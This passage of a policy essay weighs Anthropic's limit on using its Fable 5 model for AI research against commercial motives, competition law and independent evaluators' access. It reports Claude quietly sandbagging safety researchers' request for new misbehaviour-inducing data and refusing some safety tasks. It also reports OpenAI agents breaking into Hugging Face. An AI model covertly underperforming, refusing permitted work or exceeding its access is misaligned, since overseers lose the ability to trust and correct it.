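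One of Anthropic's reasons for wanting slower progress is to allow time for safety research. If the limit delays a rival by two weeks but also slows many independent safety researchers, it loses some of the delay's benefit. Nathan Lambert makes a broader version of this point in Interconnects. He considers the few people who study and explain AI outside the frontier companies crucial to keeping the technology safe, and believes that safety research depends on sharing information between companies and the public.

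The limit has hindered safety researchers less since Anthropic made it visible. A researcher now knows when Fable 5 has handed over her request, and she can use Opus 5 without this limit. She loses Fable 5's advantage over Opus 5 on the flagged part of her work, plus the time it takes to rearrange the job. She still has access to a strong research assistant and to most of Anthropic's own safety research, which the company publishes.

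Besides Anthropic's classifiers, Claude's own reluctance sometimes hinders safety research. In the February report, Anthropic said the UK AI Security Institute had found Opus 4.5 refusing some safety research tasks for dubious reasons, though such refusals were rare and easy to get around. In August, Anthropic described a case in which its own researchers asked Claude to invent new kinds of training data that would make a model misbehave, so that they could study the effect. Claude refined existing methods but avoided inventing new ones, and the researchers realised this only three days later, when someone read its notebook. Mowshowitz thinks Claude had understandable reasons to hesitate but should have refused openly.

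Neither Claude nor a classifier can easily infer from a request how the person intends to use the result. Vetting researchers would address this better than a more sensitive classifier. Until Anthropic offers vetting to AI researchers, a policy aimed at frontier companies will also hinder independent safety groups.

### Power in a few companies

Withholding research help may also give more power to the companies that already lead. *Thoughts on Claude Fable's silent safeguards* argues that if Claude really does speed up AI development, keeping that ability from everyone else makes it harder for other laboratories, academics and open-source developers to catch up. It adds that a small group at Anthropic decided almost overnight that a common use of AI belonged in the same category as bioterrorism and cyberattacks, which gives some idea of what it would be like if a few people controlled powerful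 AI.

Anthropic can't easily dismiss this worry, because it warned in its own February report that automated research could upset the balance of power within and between nations even while people remain in control of the AI. Anthropic would reply that spreading the ability widely is also dangerous. Every additional group that can build a frontier model could also build one without safeguards, and some of those groups answer to authoritarian governments.

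The complaints that determined rivals will just use other models and that the limit entrenches Anthropic can both be true only if they concern different groups. If the limit barely slows OpenAI or DeepSeek, it barely protects Anthropic from them. A large rival has its own models and enough engineers to work around a block, while a university laboratory or a small open-source project may have neither. The limit could therefore widen the gap between frontier companies and everyone else without changing much among the frontier companies.

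Withholding help might also push developers towards models that nobody can restrict. Lambert wrote that Anthropic's actions had made the people he knew who build open models more motivated. He thinks the long-run choice is between government control and openness, and that an open ecosystem is far safer. A shift towards open models would be a poor outcome for Anthropic, since anyone who downloads an open-weight model can remove its safeguards. Lambert describes only people he knew, and his account doesn't show that the limit led anyone to build a model they wouldn't have built anyway.

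### Slowing everyone instead

Anthropic wrote in its June 2026 report, *When AI builds itself*, that if the world could slow AI development effectively to gain time, "we think that would likely be a good thing". Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic warns Claude AI is building itself faster than expected* describes Anthropic's proposal as keeping open the option to slow or pause frontier development.

Anthropic has also said that it won't stop development alone. In February, it removed its commitment to halt development if its models outpaced its safety procedures. Its reason, quoted in *Anthropic narrows AI safety policy pledge* (Shapero, 2026), was that if one company paused while others carried on, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace".

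A company can consistently want everyone to slow down, refuse to slow down first, and decline to help developers it considers careless. But the limit on Fable 5 restricts only customers. In a general slowdown, Anthropic would also have to slow its own research, where Claude has the best code, the most chips and no classifier restricting it. The limit shows that Anthropic is willing to slow its rivals, as any company would be, but it is weak evidence that Anthropic would accept a slowdown itself.

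The limit might even make an agreement to slow down harder to reach. Each company has to believe the others are slowing down too, and a rival that has just lost access to a research tool may suspect that safety is a pretext. Lambert argues that AI will always be an ecosystem of many developers and that an "us against them" relationship between the leader and the rest is unstable. On the other hand, Anthropic could offer access to its best research models in return for a commitment, which it couldn't do if rivals already had that access.

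Even without this friction, a general slowdown would be difficult. The Council on Foreign Relations article *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI* argues that Anthropic is right to warn about the technology but has understated the extraordinary barriers to controlling it. Verification is one likely barrier. Outsiders with a subscription can test whether Fable 5 refuses to help with a training run, but they can't see how many agents a company has working on its next model. METR needed eleven weeks inside Anthropic to estimate the company's pace, and Anthropic then redacted much of the evidence.

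Anthropic could make its position more convincing by accepting some limit on its own use of Claude for AI R&D and letting outsiders check its compliance. The closest it has come is saying it was considering human approval of certain decisions.

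## Do restrictions on AI research protect a competitive advantage?

A developer can stay ahead of its rivals by doing research with a better model than the one it sells them. Martin Casado, a partner at the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, predicted in April 2026 that model creators would soon keep their most powerful models for themselves and leave everyone else with smaller, distilled versions. The Decoder's *The AI industry's platform trap* quotes the prediction and notes that Casado sits on the board of Cursor, which buys Claude and competes with Anthropic's own coding tool, Claude Code. He is not a neutral observer, but Anthropic has since moved some way toward what he predicted by keeping Model 2 for its own staff and limiting what customers can do with Fable 5.

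### How a private research tool could become a moat

The advantage would come from speed, because a better research tool shortens the time to the next model, which is then an even better research tool. A rival with a weaker tool would fall further behind each month, even if it learned every idea its competitor published. A shortage of chips may limit this effect, since extra research labour does little for a company that doesn't have enough of them to run the experiments.

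For an illustration, call a month of normal progress the amount by which models improved in a month before AI sped up the research. A developer leads its rivals by 4 of these months and now moves at 1.3 times the normal pace. If the rivals also move at 1.3, the gap is still 4 normal months a year later, but they now cover it faster:

4 / 1.3 = 3.1 calendar months

If a restriction holds the rivals to 1.1, the developer gains another 0.2 normal months on them every month:

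4 + 12 × (1.3 − 1.1) = 6.4 normal months

At their slower pace, the rivals need 6.4 / 1.1 = 5.8 calendar months to reach the point where the developer is now. The restriction has nearly doubled the lead. About two-thirds of the increase comes from the wider gap and the rest from the rivals' slower pace in closing it. Measured instead by how long ago the developer passed the rivals' present level, the lead is 6.4 / 1.3 = 4.9 months.

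Most of these inputs are unknown. Outsiders can compare released models, but not the ones that developers' staff are using. Even METR, working inside Anthropic, could give only a wide range for the company's pace. The rivals' pace is the hardest to find, because nobody has published a comparison of a rival's staff working with and without Fable 5. The result also depends on how long the restriction lasts and what else the rivals can use, which are the only two assumptions the table varies.

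| What rivals can use during the year | Gap after a year, in normal months | Calendar months behind |
|---|---|---|
| An equally good model all year (pace 1.3) | 4.0 | 3.1 |
| A slightly weaker model all year (1.25) | 4.6 | 3.7 |
| A much weaker model (1.1) for seven weeks, then an equally good one | 4.3 | 3.3 |
| A much weaker model for six months, then an equally good one | 5.2 | 4.0 |
| A much weaker model all year | 6.4 | 5.8 |

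The restriction creates a large lead only if it lasts and the rivals have nothing nearly as good.

### How long leads last

Epoch AI's figures suggest that neither condition holds for long. It estimates that open-weight models trail the frontier by about four months in 2026, and that a model stays ahead of all others for a median of about seven weeks. In the example, seven weeks of restriction adds only about a week to the lead. A developer that regains first place with its next model could restrict that one too, so its case would be closer to the six-month row.

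Once an open-weight model catches up, anyone can download it and run it without a classifier. But a model that matches Fable 5 on general benchmarks may still be worse at AI research. Prime Intellect's speedrun tested AI research more directly, although on a very small model. Opus 5 and Kimi K3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot, each closed about two-thirds as much of the gap to the human record as Fable 5 did.

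Soon after Anthropic's apology, The Next Web (2026) reported that experts thought the visible limit would still work against Chinese developers, who might find it nearly impossible to use Fable 5 to speed up their work. The experts may well have been right about Fable 5, but they may have overestimated the effect on China's progress, because a Chinese laboratory can run Kimi K3 on its own chips.

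However, rankings of released models probably understate the leading developers' advantage. In Interconnects, Nathan Lambert estimated that the model behind Fable 5 was ready more than two months before the public could use it. He based this on the earlier rollout of Mythos Preview, which he called an imperfect measure. If he is about right, Anthropic's staff had a head start longer than the median time at the top of the rankings, before any restriction on customers took effect. OpenAI and Google get a similar head start from their own unreleased models. Companies that have to buy their research tools get none, so a restriction probably gives the largest advantage over companies that were already well behind.

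### What the restriction costs the seller

The direct loss of sales is probably small. The Decoder, citing The Information, put Anthropic's annualised revenue in June at nearly $50 billion. At the average price, losing all of the 0.03% of traffic that Anthropic expected the original limit to affect would have cost it about $15 million a year. The actual loss is smaller because Opus now answers many of those requests, and Anthropic charges for its answers.

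A customer that runs into the limit may take its other work elsewhere too. Anthropic expected the affected requests to come from fewer than 0.1% of organisations, but those organisations build AI models and may spend far more than the average customer. If they accounted for 1% of revenue and all of them left, Anthropic would lose $500 million a year. That loss wouldn't be visible in total revenue while the company was growing fivefold in five months.

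There is better evidence of distrust, including among companies that have no plans to build a frontier model. Jonathon Ready runs a small travel app and trained two of its models himself, one that turns text into lists of numbers so that a program can compare meanings and one that reorders search results. In *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know*, Ready (2026) called the hidden limit a supply chain risk and pointed out that he now fine-tunes CLIP, a model linking images and text that was a frontier research project five years ago. If ordinary companies keep adopting frontier methods, a restriction that affects almost nobody today could later affect many of them.

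Ready complained on release day that he would never know when the limit applied. Anthropic's visible notices address that complaint, but they don't settle what Anthropic will restrict next year. The research firm SemiAnalysis complained that Fable 5 had degraded its work on GPU inference (running finished models). Anthropic's examples of restricted work did not include inference, and many companies that don't train models still need to run them efficiently.

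Anthropic's other dealings with customers made this distrust worse. According to The Decoder's summary of reporting by The Information, Anthropic asked design companies such as Figma and Canva to partner on Claude Design, its new design tool. It then added so many features shortly before launch that the tool competed with theirs. Figma withdrew, and its chief executive, Dylan Field, said publicly that Anthropic had not been consistently candid. Claude Code had already overtaken the coding tools of Cursor and Microsoft's GitHub in revenue. Some developers now worry that Anthropic will also restrict ordinary features used in AI-powered apps and keep its best technology for its own products.

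It is much less clear how many customers have left. The best-documented case is OpenAI's plan to stop supplying Cursor. AI Central's *Access Revoked* puts Cursor's annualised revenue at about $4 billion, up from $1 billion a year earlier. OpenAI's models served only a small share of Cursor's traffic, so most of its users could have carried on without them.

In early December, OpenAI reversed its decision. The Standard's *OpenAI reverses plan to cut SpaceX-owned Grok Build access to its models* reprints a Reuters report that OpenAI will keep supplying the tool, now called Grok Build, and will add its more capable Astra models. In return, SpaceX accepted stronger protections on how it uses the models and their outputs. The companies didn't disclose the financial terms, so outsiders can't tell whether OpenAI wanted the sales, trusted the new protections or wanted to end the dispute. But three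 months after publicly saying that it could not trust SpaceX to keep to its terms, OpenAI chose stricter terms over a cut-off.

### Was the Fable 5 limit about safety or advantage?

Anthropic says it limited Fable 5 to avoid speeding up developers who may have weaker safeguards. Lambert called the measure a market entrenchment tactic. Goldman notes that Anthropic had confidentially filed for a public share sale just over a week before the launch, which gave it a reason to protect its lead. That timing proves little, because a company preparing to sell shares also has reason to avoid a safety scandal. Asking what Anthropic would have done under each motive is more useful.

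| Group or activity | If the aim is safer development | If the aim is to protect Anthropic's lead | What Anthropic has done |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developers with strong safeguards | Exempt them | Restrict them too | Restricted them too |
| Independent safety researchers | Offer vetted access | Offer it only if rivals gain nothing | Announced no scheme for them |
| Anthropic's own research | Accept some limit on it | Speed it up | Sped it up, with some extra controls |
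| Its less capable models | Restrict them if they would help rivals much | Restrict them if they would help rivals much | Left Opus 5 open; restricted a small set of tasks on Opus 5.5 |
| Rival products that aren't frontier models, such as coding tools | Leave them alone | Restrict them if this gains more than it loses in sales | Left them alone |

The strongest evidence for the commercial explanation is that Anthropic does not exempt careful developers. Exempting them would reduce its lead but, at least by its own argument, would not reduce safety much. Anthropic might reply that it can't reliably judge another company's safeguards and that any exemption would be hard to police. That is a fair point about competitors' private practices, but it applies less to a university group with a published project.

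The evidence from coding tools weakly favours the safety explanation. Anthropic's terms let it act against any competing product, but its classifier covers only a narrow set of frontier LLM development tasks, according to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation*. A company mainly trying to hurt competitors could have targeted the coding tool Cursor. But Cursor is a large customer, so a company mainly interested in profit might also have left it alone.

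Anthropic's earlier conduct shows that it wanted to keep Claude from rivals before it had a safety argument for doing so. Cybernews' *Anthropic pulls the plug on OpenAI's access to Claude models* reports that OpenAI's technical staff had used Claude's coding tools before the launch of GPT-5 in 2025. Anthropic cut off OpenAI's access but offered to keep it open for benchmarking and safety evaluations. A few weeks before the cutoff, its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, had explained the decision to restrict Windsurf's access to Claude. OpenAI was reportedly about to buy Windsurf, a coding tool, and Kaplan said, "I think it would be odd for us to be selling Claude to OpenAI." This ordinary business reason would be enough to explain the Fable 5 limit even if Anthropic had no concern about safety.

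Anthropic accepts lost revenue for safety in other areas. Its biology and cybersecurity classifiers turn away paying customers who don't compete with it, and they flag far more requests than the limit on AI research was meant to. Anthropic would therefore probably restrict a dangerous use for safety reasons alone, but the classifiers don't show that it considers AI research dangerous.

The motives are also hard to separate because Anthropic's safety strategy depends on staying at the frontier, where it hopes to set standards that others copy. On this view, protecting its lead is a safety measure, so a company that sincerely believed in the strategy would usually act the same way as one seeking only profit. On the present evidence, safety plausibly explains why Anthropic chose this kind of work to restrict, but commercial interest better explains why it restricted every competitor, whatever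 safeguards they had.

### Competition law

American law treats one company's decision differently from an agreement between competitors. Section 1 of the Sherman Act forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade, while section 2 forbids a company from monopolising a market. A company acting alone can generally choose its customers. Anyone who sued Anthropic over the Fable 5 limit under section 2 would have to show that it had monopoly power or was close to getting it. That would be difficult while other companies sell comparable models and the leading company changes every few weeks.

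European law gives rivals more grounds to challenge such restrictions. Article 102 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union forbids companies from abusing a dominant position, and the European Commission published new guidelines on it in September 2026. *What's Happening In Digital Markets Competition Regulation?* (2026), a briefing by the law firm Mayer Brown, explains that the Commission considers dominance unlikely below a 40% market share. But a company with a smaller share can still be dominant if customers are locked in or find it expensive to switch. If a dominant company has built something for others to use, such as an API, restricting access may be abusive even if rivals could manage without it. The Commission also now treats a company's favouring of its own products as a separate kind of abuse.

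Mayer Brown's closest example is Meta, which the Commission ordered on 9 June 2026 to restore rival AI assistants' access to WhatsApp while the investigation continued. Meta had blocked the interface that businesses use to reach WhatsApp users, and a rival can't easily build another network with the same people on it. But a company that can't use Fable 5 for AI research can buy a different model. Anthropic could also argue that it had a safety reason for its restriction, which would be harder for Meta.

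Skadden's *New EU Dominance Guidelines Target Rebates, Self-Preferencing And Digital Platforms* (2026) calls the guidelines controversial because the Commission now relies more on presumptions of harm and less on whether an equally efficient competitor could survive the conduct. Skadden expects that companies may challenge decisions based on them in the EU courts.

Regulators are investigating the AI industry, but the actions reported so far don't concern restrictions on AI research. Bologa (2026) writes in *AI Antitrust* that authorities in America and Europe are investigating whether companies could monopolise key parts of the AI supply chain. The Federal Trade Commission, which enforces American competition law, has opened an investigation of Anthropic and OpenAI over their safety practices, according to Raw Story's *Trump admin quietly opens broad probe after handshake 'self-regulation'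 deal* (2026).

The main private lawsuit is about a proposal to slow down all AI companies. On 12 September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay asking AI companies to coordinate on the pace of development. He wrote that the government would have to waive competition law for certain safety conversations. Six days later, four consumers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI in California. *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026) describes how they built the case, *Buist v. Anthropic PBC*, almost entirely from public statements. They treat Amodei's essay as an offer and his competitors' replies as acceptance. They also cite a statement by OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, that his company did not intend to wait for an exemption, as evidence that the companies knew the legal risk.

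The plaintiffs argue that the companies had no right to settle safety concerns among themselves, and that subscribers will get less for their money if models improve more slowly, as CBS News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal deal* reports. They don't claim that the concerns are fake. The case is at an early stage. In November, the judge refused SpaceXAI's request to separate its part from the rest (Mathur-Ashton, 2026, *SpaceXAI Can't Sever Claims In AI Antitrust Class Action*). As of September, American enforcers had not taken a position on such agreements. A senior official said that month that they needed to hear more about proposed safety collaborations before deciding whether these were a problem (Perlman, 2026, *EU Antitrust Chief Says AI Competition Mitigates Risk*).

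In the United States, a company takes little legal risk by restricting its rivals, but an agreement between rivals to slow down has already led to a lawsuit. If a joint slowdown would do more for safety, as Anthropic's own reasoning suggests, competition law currently makes the less useful measure easier to take.

### Trade secrets and outside evaluators

Concern about helping competitors also affects what outsiders can learn about a developer's research. In September 2026, Amodei said that outside evaluators should be able to publish their main findings without editorial control, and OpenAI said something similar days later. *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*, a Reuters investigation reprinted in The Indian Express, reported that Anthropic and OpenAI were privately seeking significant control over those publications. Its sources said the companies feared leaks of trade secrets,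 especially by evaluators who work inside one company and might later help another.

The companies considered having their own staff watch the evaluators at work and barring evaluators from working inside two companies at once. The second rule would protect secrets but make it harder for one team to compare companies. The bigger problem is that a company's most valuable secrets can also be evidence about its risks. To judge whether AI is speeding up a company's research dangerously, an evaluator needs to know how the company uses its models, how much compute it has and which methods worked, all of which a competitor would also want to know.

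Anthropic and OpenAI disputed parts of this account. Anthropic said evaluators it had worked with before controlled their own methods and conclusions, although it reserved the right to approve reports by new evaluators. OpenAI said it did not want to approve the full text of reports but did redact confidential information. Reuters' sources said Anthropic was still seeking strict control on 5 October but had softened its position by 8 October.

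CNA summarised the terms of METR's access, which Anthropic announced on 15 October. Six METR staff got company computers, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. Their access excluded customer data, legally privileged information and model architecture. Anthropic can't veto METR's findings, but it can require redactions in narrow categories agreed beforehand. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified, provided it doesn't reveal what Anthropic removed.

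METR's access is the highest of three levels. Evaluators at the lowest level do narrow reviews and need Anthropic's approval to publish. Those in the middle get more information and can publish without approval, subject to redactions they may challenge. Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026) reports that Anthropic compared the arrangement to bank supervision, in which regulators station examiners inside the largest banks. Anthropic's arrangement is less independent than bank supervision, because Anthropic can choose its evaluators and decide which of their findings to redact, and a bank can't do either with its examiners.

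These terms are still better than the ones METR had earlier in the year. When METR reviewed Anthropic's February report on automated research, it worked from outside the company, though it saw five passages that Anthropic had removed from the public version and got answers to more than two dozen questions. But the new terms let Anthropic redact much of the evidence in METR's autumn report.

Evaluators also have reasons for caution that are not in any contract. In August, METR and Redwood Research published their investigation of how OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models. They planned to spend two days at OpenAI but needed six, over three visits, because the first sets of transcripts had gaps. They stood by their findings and praised the access they eventually got. But they said that the way they drafted, edited and redacted the report was influenced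 by the risk that it would discourage developers from inviting evaluators after serious incidents.
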